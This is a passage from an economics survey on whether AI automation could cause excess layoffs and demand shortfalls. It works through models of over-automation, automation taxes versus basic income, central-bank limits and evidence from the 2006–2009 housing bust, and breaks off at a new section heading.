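If the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, automating a task saves a firm 0.7 (s). Workers spend half of their income in the sector (λ = 0.5) and make up 30 percent of lost pay (η = 0.3), so each automated task reduces spending in the sector by 0.35 (ℓ). With seven firms, each bears one-seventh of that loss, or 0.05. If k is 1, each firm acting alone automates 0.7 − 0.05, or 65 percent of its tasks. If the firms decided jointly, they would automate 0.7 − 0.35, or 35 percent.

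At 65 percent automation, worker income falls to 54.5 percent of its starting level, compared with 75.5 percent at 35 percent automation. Owners also do worse, with profit per task only about 0.016 higher than with no automation, compared with 0.061 higher at 35 percent.

Suppose the seven firms have agreed to stop automating at 35 percent, and one of them goes to 65 percent. It gains 0.045 per task, while the six others lose 0.015 each, or 0.09 together, which is twice the first firm's gain. But each of the others can also gain 0.045 by doing the same. Once all seven have done it, each has gained 0.045 from its own automation and lost 0.09 from everyone else's, so each is 0.045 worse off than under the agreement.

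| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Worker income | Profit gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 75.5% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 63.3% | 0.046 |
| 7 | 65% | 54.5% | 0.016 |
| Very many | 70% | 51% | 0 |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that excess automation is worst in industries with many small companies. In the formula, the excess does grow with the number of firms, but most of it appears with the first few rivals. Two firms produce half of the maximum excess and seven produce 86 percent, so breaking up a seven-firm industry would make little difference.

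Their claim that over-automation hurts both workers and owners means that both are worse off than if firms had jointly held back, not that they are worse off than before AI. The 35 percent benchmark is the automation rate that maximizes profits. Workers still lose a quarter of their income at that rate, so anyone who gives weight to their losses would want less automation.

### When automation is a prisoner's dilemma

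If AI needs no integration work (k = 0), a firm automates either everything or nothing. With the numbers above, the owners have no dilemma, because automating a task saves 0.7 and costs the sector 0.35 in sales. The firms as a group therefore earn most by automating everything.

Now let AI cost 0.8, so that it saves only 0.2 per task. A firm's profit per task, compared with no automation anywhere, is then:

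| | Six rivals keep their workers | Six rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its workers | 0 | −0.30 |
| Firm automates | +0.15 | −0.15 |

Automating leaves the firm 0.15 better off in both columns, so all seven firms automate and end up at −0.15, although they could have stayed at 0. In the original prisoner's dilemma, two suspects confess for the same reason, even though both would be better off if neither did.

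Under these spending assumptions, automation leaves owners as a group worse off only if AI saves less than 35 percent of the wage, because the savings are then smaller than the sales the sector loses. When AI is much cheaper than that, owners no longer face this problem, but workers still lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo were also concerned about mediocre automation, but because it adds little productivity.

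"Better" AI can also mean AI that produces more per task than a person does. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, this gives firms a further reason to automate, because a firm that automates more than its rivals can take customers from them. When every firm automates more, market shares stay the same. Total spending depends on workers' incomes, so the extra output only lowers prices.

### Why a tax on automation works in the model and basic income does not

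A policy can change how much a firm automates only if it changes what the firm gains from automating one more task. A universal basic income doesn't change that gain. It pays everyone the same whether or not AI has replaced them, so it raises each firm's sales by an amount that doesn't depend on how much the firm automates. A tax on profits doesn't change the firm's choice either. If the tax is 30 percent, for example, the automation rate that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes the 70 percent the firm keeps.

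A tax on each automated task does change how much firms automate. The right rate equals the loss each task imposes on rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 0.30 in the example. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax; the usual case is a tax on pollution.

| Policy, with seven firms | Tasks automated | Best rate for the firms together | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Basic income of any size | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
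| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 points |
| Workers make up 60% of lost pay, not 30% | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | none |

Wage insurance or retraining that raises η makes firms automate slightly more, but it reduces excess automation because displaced workers remain customers and more of the automation is worthwhile.

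Agreements between firms do not solve the problem either. If four of the seven firms joined a pact, they would cut their automation to 50 percent, while the other three would stay at 65 percent and share the benefit. Each member would also earn more by breaking the pact.

The tax makes everyone better off only if some of the revenue goes back to the firms. It raises 0.105 per task. If the government kept all of it, profits would be 0.044 below their level before AI, and owners would prefer the trap. Owners need 0.06 back to do as well as they would in the trap, which leaves 0.045 for displaced workers.

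A government would also have to know η. If displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs, η exceeds 1, automation adds to demand, and the correct policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll records and procurement audits could show how much each firm automates. That seems optimistic for white-collar work, where much of the displacement may come from firms not hiring, which leaves no payroll record. A tax in only one country could push automation abroad.

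Basic income can still help in a slump because it supports spending. The ranking is based only on whether a policy corrects firms' incentives. In the extreme case where AI does nearly all work, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reverse their ranking. Automating everything is then efficient, so an automation tax has nothing to correct, and they favor a basic income funded by taxing profits.

### How the result depends on where the money goes

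In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Relaxing this assumption changes little. Instead of automating 65 percent of tasks, firms in the example would automate 64 percent if owners spent a fifth of their profits in the sector, and 61 percent if they spent half.

The result depends far more on where the money spent on AI goes. At 65 percent automation, firms pay 0.41 per task for AI and its integration, nearly as much as the 0.455 that workers have lost. In the model, none of this money returns to the sector, although it is income for engineers, consultants and AI companies. If the recipients spent a fifth of it in the sector, the excess automation would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 17. If they spent half of it there, as workers do, firms would automate too little. Each firm alone would stop at 72 percent, although the firms together would do best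 by automating everything. Half is probably too high, since much of the money goes to chips and data centers, and η already covers any of these jobs that displaced workers take. Still, whether firms automate too much or too little depends on how AI companies and their suppliers spend their revenue.

Another weakness is the definition of a sector. Workers don't spend half their income on the product of one industry. If they spend 2 percent of it on software, excess automation in a seven-firm software industry is about 1 percentage point. The excess is large only if the "sector" is something like all mass-market goods and services. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rightly argue that a single sector understates the problem, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. But the broader the sector, the harder it is for money to leave it. If the sector is the whole economy, lost wages reduce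 total demand only if somebody saves the money and nobody borrows or invests those savings.

Lower wages weaken the incentive to automate but don't remove the externality. If pay in the example falls by 20 percent, firms automate 46 percent of tasks, although as a group they would do best at 22 percent. The excess automation disappears only when workers cost no more than AI, and by then they have lost most of their spending power.

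Firms in the model also decide only once, but real companies can watch one another and respond. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would help, because automation is hard to undo and hard for rivals to see. But rivals can easily see some of it. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, publicly predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Displaced workers may also find new jobs over time, which could help.

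### Why over-automation is not yet a recession

Output never falls in the basic model, because each task yields one unit of the product whether a person or a machine does it, and the price drops until customers buy everything. Suppose each firm has one unit of tasks and customers outside the sector spend 10 in total. Automating 65 percent of tasks then lowers the price by about 12 percent, and the firms sell as much as before. Customers who kept their incomes gain from the lower price, but the model leaves out this gain because it measures welfare as the sum of money wages and profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this understates the benefit to consumers when AI raises output.

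The model has no spiral either, for the same reason that the trap is hard to escape: a firm's best automation rate does not depend on its sales. It therefore does not cut more jobs when rivals' layoffs reduce its sales, so the feedback from lost sales to further job cuts is zero. Firms still cut too many jobs, but all of the cuts happen in the first round.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest testing the model by looking for falling profits amid mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. They say displacement is not yet large enough for this test. Even if it were, higher profits would not refute the model, because profits rise slightly in the seven-firm example.

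Economists' main objection is that the wages firms save must go somewhere. An appendix to *The AI Layoff Trap* replies that owners could spend the money, but rich people already own most of what mass-market companies sell and buy luxuries instead. Those companies would struggle to move into luxuries because their factories, brands and staff are hard to convert. Displaced workers could find new jobs, but past layoffs have led to lasting losses of earnings. Minimum wages and the cost of living also limit how far wages can fall.

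Money spent on luxuries may not return to mass-market companies, but that doesn't mean it leaves the economy, since the people who renovate mansions and staff expensive hotels earn wages too. Imas also doubts that the rich will run out of things to buy, because air conditioning, foreign travel and video games all created demand that earlier generations could not have imagined.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas largely concede the point about interest rates. If rates fall until other people borrow and spend the owners' savings, demand only shifts from some firms to others, and the usual economic argument does not justify a tax. They see a real loss if interest rates are already near zero and cannot fall enough, or if displaced workers cannot borrow against their future pay. The first case looked remote in December 2026, when investors were debating whether the Fed would raise rates.

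This concession greatly narrows the result. Competition can lead each firm to ignore the customers it takes from other firms, but the economy as a whole loses spending only if something also stops prices, interest rates and credit from adjusting.

### When automation becomes self-fulfilling

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) adds the missing link from weak sales to more automation. It models law offices, design studios and similar firms in one city or region, all of which already use AI. Some keep a full team of specialists working with it, and others let it do much of the team's work. A full team provides a better service and leaves the firm with more of each dollar of sales, but the firm must pay salaries even when business is slow, whereas it pays for AI only when it has work for it. Firms therefore prefer a full team when they are busy and rely more on AI when they are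 short of customers.

An invented example shows how this creates a trap. Each firm's team costs $100,000 a month. Before paying the team's salaries, a firm keeps 75 cents of each sales dollar with the team and 50 cents without it. Workers spend half of their pay on local services, and the firms' owners live elsewhere. Each firm sells $430,000 a month if all firms keep their teams and $380,000 if none do.

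| Monthly profit | Others keep teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its team | $222,500 | $185,000 |
| Firm automates | $215,000 | $190,000 |

In this example, a firm does best by doing what the others do. If all keep their teams, no firm wants to automate. If all have automated, a firm that rebuilds its team loses $5,000 a month, even though every firm would earn $32,500 more if all rebuilt. Banerjee and Wang describe the reverse of what economists in the 1980s called a "big push", in which factories become profitable only if many open together and their workers buy one another's products.

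Firms reorganize at different times, and each has to guess how much business there will be until its next chance to change. Their expectations can therefore decide the outcome. From the same starting point, firms automate if they expect others to do so and rebuild their teams if they expect a recovery. An improvement in AI can also lead a region's firms to automate when keeping their teams would still be more profitable for everyone, and the layoffs can continue after AI has stopped improving. This process is self-reinforcing, as a spiral requires, but it ends once every firm has automated.

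The policy conclusion also changes. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms go back to automating too much as soon as the government drops the tax. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms with teams, much as carmakers with few electric vehicles buy credits from carmakers with many under rules in California and China. The payments cost the government nothing and end once all firms have rebuilt their teams, because by then no firm wants to automate. Firms may also need some assurance that others will rebuild.

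However, the trap arises only under fairly special conditions. In the invented example, a team must cost between $95,000 and about $108,600 a month. At lower costs every firm keeps its team, and at higher costs every firm automates, regardless of what the others do. The range narrows if displaced workers quickly find other jobs and keep spending locally.

Payments for AI must also go to a supplier outside the region, and a city has no interest rate of its own that could fall in response. This describes Cleveland, or a country that imports its AI, better than the United States as a whole, where many of the large AI companies are based.

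### Harm without a shortage of customers

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) reaches a similar policy conclusion without assuming a lack of demand. In its model, automation can be excessive even with a single firm, because displaced workers cannot borrow.

A worker whose occupation is automated earns less for some years, then moves to another occupation and recovers part of the loss. If she can't borrow against her later income, she has to cut her spending at once instead of spreading the loss over her lifetime. A firm deciding whether to automate discounts future costs and benefits at the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people who are not short of money. It therefore gives too little weight to wages lost early on, when displaced workers need them most.

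Beraja and Zorzi match their model to US data since 1980 and calculate the best tax on automation investment. It starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.8 percent more consumption, workers in other occupations lose 0.19 percent, and society as a whole gains a modest 0.2 percent. Giving the average displaced worker the same benefit directly would take a payment of about $20,000. In total, these payments would cost far more than the US budgets for workers displaced by trade.

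This is a better-founded reason to slow automation than the demand externality, because the difficulty of borrowing after losing a job is well documented and the calculation allows interest rates to adjust. The argument applies less well to white-collar workers. Beraja and Zorzi note that language AI tends to affect skilled, higher-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than the factory workers and cashiers replaced by earlier machines. A programmer who has already borrowed heavily for a house might be an exception.

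*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models who receives the income from automation when prices are free to adjust. When automation makes it harder for workers to gain new skills, old equipment loses value quickly, and few households share in the profits, consumption ends up lower than it would have been without automation. With larger productivity gains and wider ownership, consumption rises. Current US data on AI adoption, share ownership and spending habits put the country near the boundary between these two scenarios. Both are long-run outcomes, so the lower consumption in the first is a lasting loss of living standards rather than a recession.

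## Models of the whole economy: when lost wages become a slump

Whether others spend the money that displaced workers lose depends on prices, wages and interest rates across the economy. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model how AI could cause a slump and what a central bank could do about it.

### How output can fall while the economy becomes more productive

The model divides people into workers, who spend everything they earn, and owners, the richest 10 percent, who live on income from capital. Owners value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger part of each extra dollar as they get richer. AI increases the share of tasks that machines do, which in the model equals the owners' share of national income. In the numerical example, that share rises from 40 to 43 percent.

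Suppose an economy starts with an output of 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. Automation moves 3 from workers to owners, and workers spend 3 less. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) unchanged, saving pays as well as before, so owners do not spend enough to make up the difference. Firms expect weak sales, so they do not invest more either. Output falls by 3, and because workers now receive 57 percent of it, they lose another 1.71 and cut their spending again, and so on. If spending by owners and firms stays constant, the feedback strength *f* is 0.57, and the total loss of output is 3/(1 − 0.57), or about 7.

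Output settles at 93. Workers get 53. Owners get 40, the same as before, because weaker sales have wiped out their gain. The slump lasts as long as the real interest rate does not change, but it does not keep getting worse. With the paper's numbers, employment ends up about 13 percent lower. It falls by more than output because each remaining worker produces more.

That is a large effect for a modest amount of automation. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, the labor share falls by about 4 points instead of 3, yet unemployment is only 4.6 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that somebody always buys what the economy produces, while Fornaro and Wolf assume, in this version of their model, that the central bank never responds. Both assumptions are extreme, and the gap between the results shows how strongly the results depend on them.

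Fornaro and Wolf call the outcome a "paradox of productivity", because even the firms that automate may sell less than before. Unemployment alone understates the damage because the slump also discourages investment, so the economy never builds many of the machines that would have made it richer.

The model probably exaggerates how much white-collar workers would cut back. They have savings, and many own shares, whereas workers in the model have neither. With an MPC of 0.7 instead of 1, the same simple arithmetic gives a 3.5 percent fall in output, half as large. On the other hand, everyone in the model knows the future, so nobody saves more out of fear of losing a job.

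### How lower interest rates turn the slump into a boom

If the central bank instead lowers real interest rates enough to maintain full employment, the same AI produces a boom. Owners spend more because saving is less attractive, and firms can build machines more cheaply. In the example, output eventually rises by about 10 percent, from 100 to 110. Workers' share shrinks to 57 percent, but they still receive nearly 63, compared with 60 before AI and 53 in the slump.

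Workers' spending drops at first, because their share of income falls before the boom has raised output much. Investment keeps up demand in the meantime, and the real interest rate needed for full employment rises for a while. The central bank has to cut that rate below its original level only when this investment fades.

Firms in the model invest early because they know the central bank will keep sales strong later. Companies that doubted this would presumably invest less, and the slump could begin much sooner.

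### Why a central bank may be unable to cut

Inflation is the first of the two obstacles Fornaro and Wolf find. If the labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent, output per worker must rise by 5.3 percent to keep real wages at full employment from falling. But if all the automation in the example happened at once, before firms had built any new machines, output per worker would rise by only 0.6 percent, and real wages would have to fall by more than 4 percent for firms to keep everyone employed.

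Employers rarely cut the dollar amount they pay workers, so real wages fall mainly when prices rise. With pay frozen, prices in this example would have to rise by nearly 5 percent. A central bank that prevented this would have to accept unemployment instead.

In the paper's simulation, automation arrives over several years. Inflation rises at first and then drops slightly below target as new machines raise productivity. Before he became Fed chairman, Warsh argued that AI's productivity gains would hold inflation down. In this model, that happens only in the later years. Mediocre AI makes inflation worse because it adds little to productivity.

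The AI investment boom can raise prices too. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, the boom makes memory chips and energy more expensive, while high share prices support spending before the productivity gains arrive. Companies have also borrowed for investments that have not yet earned a return. Raising interest rates to stop inflation could lower share prices and hurt lenders, but protecting lenders would let inflation build. A central bank in that position could not easily cut rates to help unemployed office workers.

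The other obstacle is the lower limit on interest rates. Cash pays zero interest, so if a central bank pushed rates far below zero, people would take their money out of banks and hold cash. Once rates are near zero, the central bank can do little more by cutting them, which economists call a liquidity trap. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, the economy falls into one after the investment boom ends, and unemployment and weak investment then persist.

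This result depends heavily on how far the central bank can cut interest rates. In the simulation, safe bonds initially pay a real return of 0.5 percent and the real rate cannot go below zero, so the central bank can cut by only half a point. With 2 percent inflation, an interest rate of zero means a *real* rate of −2 percent, which would allow a cut of 2.5 points. Avoiding the trap in the simulation requires a real rate only slightly below zero, so a central bank that kept inflation at 2 percent could probably avoid it. More automation than in the simulation would require a deeper cut.

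Fornaro and Wolf propose that governments subsidize wages or cut taxes on labor. If a tax on owners funds the subsidy, workers have more to spend and employers' costs fall, which restrains prices. The subsidy therefore helps against both weak demand and inflation, although it does not slow automation the way a tax on AI would. When the economy is already at full employment, however, the extra consumption forces the central bank to raise interest rates, and firms invest less.

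### Why one interest rate cannot suit both sectors

Fornaro and Wolf treat the economy as a single labor market, but AI will probably affect law firms long before it affects plumbers. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, divides the economy into a sector that adopts AI, with 30 percent of spending and workers, and a sector that does not. In the model, wages cannot fall at first, prices adjust slowly, and workers cannot change sectors.

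The paper compares augmentation, where AI makes each worker 3 percent more productive, with automation, where AI raises the share of tasks that machines do from 30 to 34 percent. At full employment, either would raise the sector's output by about 2 percent.

Even augmentation causes some unemployment. A firm whose accountants work 3 percent faster needs fewer of them unless it attracts more business. It doesn't attract enough because it passes only part of its savings on to customers. If prices could adjust immediately, this unemployment would disappear.

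Automation is harder on workers because it takes away their tasks directly. It also raises firms' costs, because all firms in the sector want more machines at the same time and the supply is fixed, so the price of using them goes up. Firms then charge more and sell less. In the paper's model, about 4 percent of the AI sector's workers become unemployed if the central bank does nothing.

That is just over 1 percent of all workers, but getting them back to work takes a surprisingly large cut.

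| | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate cut needed for full employment | 1.48 points | 3.34 points |
| Interest rate after the cut (4.17% before) | 2.68% | 0.83% |
| Inflation at full employment | about 0.8% | about 2.7% |
| Cut needed if workers can change sectors freely | 0.44 points | 1.05 points |

The cut has to be so large because the central bank cannot direct spending to the sector that needs it. After the cut, 70 cents of every extra dollar people spend goes to the other sector, where everyone already has a job. Firms there cannot produce more, so they raise prices. The central bank has to accept about 2 points of extra inflation for each point it takes off unemployment.

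A central bank that started with interest rates at 3 percent could not make the cut needed to respond to automation without going below zero. It would reach the lower limit on rates even though AI had displaced only a small part of the workforce.

The central bank may not be able to detect the problem from headline inflation. Augmentation lowers prices in the AI sector, while the rate cut raises them elsewhere. If the AI sector makes up 70 percent of the economy, the two changes almost cancel out. With automation, prices rise in both sectors.

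The figures for workers who can change sectors suggest that retraining would help more than almost anything else in the model. Rate cuts may discourage it, because someone whose old job seems safe has less reason to leave a shrinking industry. Making machines easier to move between sectors reduces the rate cut needed under augmentation to 1.06 percentage points but increases it under automation to 4.09, because the AI sector then draws machines away from other sectors.

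The slump in this model is temporary because Brault and colleagues assume that wages and prices become fully flexible after the first period. The model also has no spending loop. All households share one budget, and their total spending depends only on the interest rate, so a layoff does not cause anyone to buy less. The model therefore shows that unemployment can arise even if workers and owners have the same spending habits, but it cannot show whether that unemployment would spread.

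### How much spending somebody else must replace

Imas worked out how far the labor share can fall before output does. In the simple version described earlier, in which nobody invests, let *g* be the factor by which lower prices raise baseline consumption, the spending that does not depend on income. With the MPCs used there and an initial labor share of 60 percent, output holds up as long as that share, in percent, stays above

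100 × (80 − 38*g*)/70.

If lower prices do not raise baseline consumption (*g* = 1), any fall in the labor share from its starting level of 60 percent reduces output. If they raise it by 10 percent, the labor share can fall to about 55 percent before output drops. At a labor share of 45 percent, the level in Anthropic's extreme scenario, baseline consumption must be about 28 percent higher to keep output from dropping. If baseline consumption more than doubles, output does not drop even when workers earn nothing.

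Imas concludes that output is unlikely to fall, but under the formula a moderate drop in the labor share can be enough to reduce it. The implausible assumption is that nobody invests what the owners save.

A second version of the model adds investment, which is normally 15 percent of output. If the labor share collapses to 5 percent, firms would have to invest more than half of output to keep output from falling. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to bring about that much investment, output drops from 100 to about 37. But with a labor share of 45 percent, firms would have to invest only about a quarter of output. An AI building boom could plausibly supply that for a few years, so the danger would come when construction slowed.

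Imas also describes a slower way output could fall, based on a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In this model, software lasts longer as technology improves, and old programs compete with the people who write new ones. Programmers' pay rises at first and then falls. Young people earn less, so they save less, and over time the economy has less capital. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent but ends up 4.2 percent below its starting level. If people save much more of their pay, they end up permanently better off.

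The problem in Benzell's model is too little saving, while in Fornaro and Wolf's model owners save too much. Giving money to people who will spend it therefore helps in Fornaro and Wolf's model but may hurt in Benzell's. Imas favors a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, because it would support both spending and saving. Each period in Benzell's model lasts 30 to 40 years, so it describes a slow decline across generations that governments would have plenty of time to notice.

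### Who owns the gains

Bayraktar calculates that each dollar that AI profits add to shareholders' wealth raises consumption by only 1.6 cents, because stock ownership is so concentrated. The richest 1 percent of Americans hold about half of all corporate shares and stock funds, and the poorer half of the population holds 1.1 percent.

Bayraktar's 1.6 cents is spending out of a dollar of wealth, so it can't be compared directly with Imas's MPC of 0.2 for owners, which is spending out of a dollar of income. If shares return 5 percent, a dollar of wealth earns 5 cents a year, and 1.6 cents is about a third of that. So owners do spend part of their gains, though far less than workers would.

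Bayraktar's finding that the United States is near the boundary between good and bad outcomes deserves little weight, because it depends on two values that Bayraktar chose for illustration and did not measure. For each dollar of AI profits, the calculation assumes that exposed workers lose 2.5 cents and other workers gain 0.5 cents. If the loss were 2 cents, the country would be on the other side of the boundary.

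The model shows more clearly which policies could matter. Raising the share of automation profits that goes to American households from zero to 60 percent increases consumption by only about 1.5 percent if the same wealthy people own the stock. If AI makes it easier instead of harder for people to move into skilled work, consumption nearly doubles at the same level of automation. Even in the favorable scenario, where total consumption rises by 18 percent, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17 percent less. Prices are flexible throughout, so none of these losses comes from a shortage of customers.

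### What happens when displaced workers look for jobs

Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, find much larger job losses, for reasons unrelated to spending. In their model, AI learns from the workers who use it and makes them more productive, but it occasionally gives an employer the chance to replace one of them. The worker and employer then renegotiate. If they agree, the worker stays for lower pay. Otherwise, AI takes over the job.

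AI's capability grows at the rate

*μH* − *δ*,

where *H* is the share of people with jobs, *μ* is how fast AI learns from each of them, and *δ* is how fast its performance deteriorates, for example because of new errors. More capable AI displaces more workers, but then it has fewer people to learn from and improves more slowly. Employment can settle where *H* = *δ*/*μ*, the point at which AI learns just fast enough to make up for its deterioration.

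When Wang and Wong fit the model to US data, employment ends up 23 percent lower, with about half of the loss coming within five years, and productivity roughly triples. Employment may rise and fall along the way. When many people have lost their jobs, AI deteriorates, firms replace fewer workers, and employment recovers until AI has learned enough to displace them again. Under some assumptions, many different paths are possible from the same starting point. The model also has an outcome in which AI keeps improving without limit and employment rises modestly, because workers who use AI become so productive.

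The 23 percent figure depends on the assumption that AI stops improving when fewer people work with it. But AI companies also improve their systems with more computing power and better training methods, which do not require millions of employed users. The cycles are even more doubtful, since they require AI to get worse when unemployment is high. They are also not recessions in the usual sense, because firms in the model sell everything they produce and no central bank sets interest rates. Wang and Wong recommend subsidizing jobs that AI could replace, as Fornaro and Wolf do for jobs in general, but for a different reason. In Wang and Wong's model, workers benefit others by teaching AI and by making it worthwhile for firms to offer jobs.

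*Displacement Is Endogenous* (October 2026) also simulates people searching for jobs, but AI systems apply for the same jobs. As the first section explained, the extra unemployment falls from 7.2 percentage points to nearly zero as demand elasticity rises. With an elasticity of 2, unemployment jumps by about 9 points when AI arrives. The increase shrinks to 2.9 points halfway through the run, then grows to 4.5 by the end. Of the people who lose their jobs to AI, 94 percent find work again at some point.

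Cheaper AI causes less unemployment in this simulation because lower costs let firms expand and hire. Unemployment rises by 9.2 percentage points if AI costs as much as a human worker, but by 4.1 points if it costs 30 percent less. This is consistent with the other warnings about mediocre automation.

However, the reassuring results at high elasticities cannot hold for the whole economy. If all prices fall by 1 percent and incomes stay the same, people can afford about 1 percent more, not 4 or 8 percent. One industry can grow that much by drawing spending away from others, but those industries then lose sales. The simulation also leaves out the effect of layoffs on spending, so its firms can expand even if many of their customers have lost their jobs. The simulation is therefore better evidence about a single field such as software than about white-collar work as a whole.

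### The claim of an explosive spiral

Of the papers covered here, only *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) claims a spiral that never settles. Chen presents it as a stress test, and it describes much the same sequence as the Citrini memo: firms replace workers, demand falls short, profits come under pressure, and firms automate faster. New tasks for people counteract this cycle. Depending on how fast AI improves, the labor share either holds up, falls to a new stable level, or collapses to zero.

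The mathematics does not support the last case. Chen's proof includes a formula for when the economy is stable, but the formula has the wrong sign for the argument. Taken literally, it implies that faster displacement makes the economy more stable and that creating new tasks faster makes it less stable, which is the opposite of what the accompanying text states.

The spiral also depends on firms repeatedly overestimating their sales. Chen defines the pressure on profits as the gap between expected and actual sales, so if firms learned to expect weak sales, the pressure would disappear and the loop would stop. A collapse of the labor share to zero is also hard to reconcile with Chen's estimate that AI will take over only about half of all tasks. The equations for the spiral contain no interest rate, so a central bank cannot respond in the model.

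Chen's "Ghost GDP" is a more modest concept than the memo's. Chen defines it as the growth of output minus the growth of labor income, which is the rate at which the labor share falls. It is worth watching, but a high value does not mean that output has no buyers. Chen also points out that displacement would probably appear first as jobs that firms never create, which are hard to detect in official statistics. That seems right, and it means that spending could slow before layoffs rise.

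### When a shortfall arises and when it lasts

Fairly modest displacement can cause a demand shortfall. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, moving 3 percent of national income from workers to owners is enough to cause one if the central bank does nothing. A shortfall is more likely when displacement is fast, wages and prices adjust slowly, and owners do not quickly invest what they save.

The shortfall can last only if interest rates stay too high for years and governments fail to replace enough of workers' lost income. Rates could stay too high because they have reached their lower limit or because inflation prevents a cut. Both conditions could hold at once, for example if an AI investment boom ended while inflation was still high. But inflation would then probably ease as demand weakened, and the central bank could start cutting rates.

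Even a lasting shortfall need not become a spiral. Feedback strength is about 0.57 in Fornaro and Wolf's example and 0.62 in Imas's pre-AI example, both well below 1, the level needed for a spiral. Neither model includes missed mortgage payments or fear of job loss, so the true figure could be higher.

| Model | Owners' spending | Wages | Interest rates | New jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
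| Fornaro and Wolf, no response | They save much of their gains | Adjust slowly | Real rate stays fixed | No new kinds of work | Lasting but stable slump |
| Fornaro and Wolf, full response | Same | Adjust slowly | Move as needed | Investment keeps everyone employed | No slump, some early inflation |
| Fornaro and Wolf, lower limit | Same | Adjust slowly | Cannot go below zero | Too few after the investment boom | Boom, then a lasting slump |
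| Brault and colleagues | No separate owners | Cannot fall at first | One rate for both sectors | Workers cannot change sectors in the main version | Temporary slump without a large cut |
| Imas | 20 cents of each extra dollar | Labor share falls by assumption | Absent, or cannot fall enough | None | Lasting slump if prices and investment do not raise demand enough |
| Bayraktar | Rises slowly with wealth | Flexible | Flexible | People can gain or lose skills | No slump, but possibly lower consumption for good |
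| Wang and Wong | Plays no role | Workers and firms bargain | No central bank | Firms create more jobs | No demand slump, but large job losses and possible cycles |
| *Displacement Is Endogenous* | Plays no role | Fixed | None | Firms expand when AI is cheap | No demand slump; 0.3 to 7.2 points more unemployment, depending on elasticity |
| Chen | Low whenever workers' MPC is high | No rule for how they adjust | None | Grow more slowly than AI improves | Lasting instability, but the proof fails |

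## Past recessions: how job losses fed on themselves

Past US recessions provide evidence on debt and fear, the two loops missing from those feedback estimates. Economists have also studied how long workers earn less after losing their jobs and whether firms automate faster in a slump. None of the studies below measured *f* for the whole economy, but they show which loops were strong and under what conditions.

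### Debt and local spending, 2006–2009

US house prices fell by 30 percent between 2006 and 2009. Households in the worst-hit tenth of zip codes lost 45 percent of their net worth, while those in the least-affected tenth gained slightly. *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump* (Mian, Rao and Sufi, 2013) uses these differences to measure how lost wealth affects spending. It estimates purchases from a sample of MasterCard transactions in each county and from new car registrations in each zip code.

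Spending fell by about 6 to 8 percent in places where falling house prices cut households' net worth by 10 percent. People spent 5 to 7 cents less for each dollar their homes lost in value. The average household lost $48,000 of housing wealth, which at that rate would have cut its spending by $2,400 to $3,400. Actual spending fell by only about $1,700 per household, perhaps because it would have grown if house prices hadn't fallen.

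A collapse in construction could have lowered both house prices and spending, so Mian and colleagues used geography to check their result. Cities surrounded by water and hills can't easily add houses, so prices there rose and fell further, but the share of workers in construction was no larger than elsewhere. When the researchers used only the price differences that geography explains, the estimated effect was slightly larger.

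Debt made the losses much more damaging. People cut spending three times as much per dollar lost in zip codes where mortgages averaged 90 percent of home values as in those where they averaged 30 percent. Lenders reduced credit lines more in indebted and poorer areas, and homeowners there had more trouble refinancing at lower interest rates.

The same research contains the most direct evidence that people lost jobs because others spent less. Businesses that sell locally, such as restaurants and shops, cut more jobs in counties with larger housing losses, while businesses that sell nationwide did not. Mian and colleagues' estimate of 5 to 7 cents includes this local feedback, which they cannot separate from the direct effects of lost wealth and tighter credit.

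*Wealth shocks, unemployment shocks and consumption*, based on a 2009 survey of older Americans, estimates that people cut spending by only 1 cent per dollar of lost housing wealth. Some of the gap may come from local feedback, since a waiter can lose his job when his neighbors stop eating out, even if he doesn't own a house. But older homeowners may also behave differently, and people don't report their spending or home values very accurately.

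Economists also dispute the role of debt. According to Equitable Growth's *How important was leverage after the U.S. housing bubble burst?*, Kaplan, Mitman and Violante found that household debt had little separate effect once they accounted for the fall in house prices. If they are right, people cut spending because their homes lost value, regardless of how much they had borrowed. A household with a small mortgage would then be less protected than Mian and colleagues' results suggest.

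In an AI slump, this loop would start with workers losing pay instead of with falling house prices. House prices would fall only if enough of those workers missed mortgage payments or had to sell their homes. The evidence from 2006 to 2009 covers what happens after house prices fall, but not how many well-paid people would have to lose their jobs to bring prices down.

### How fear of unemployment raises saving

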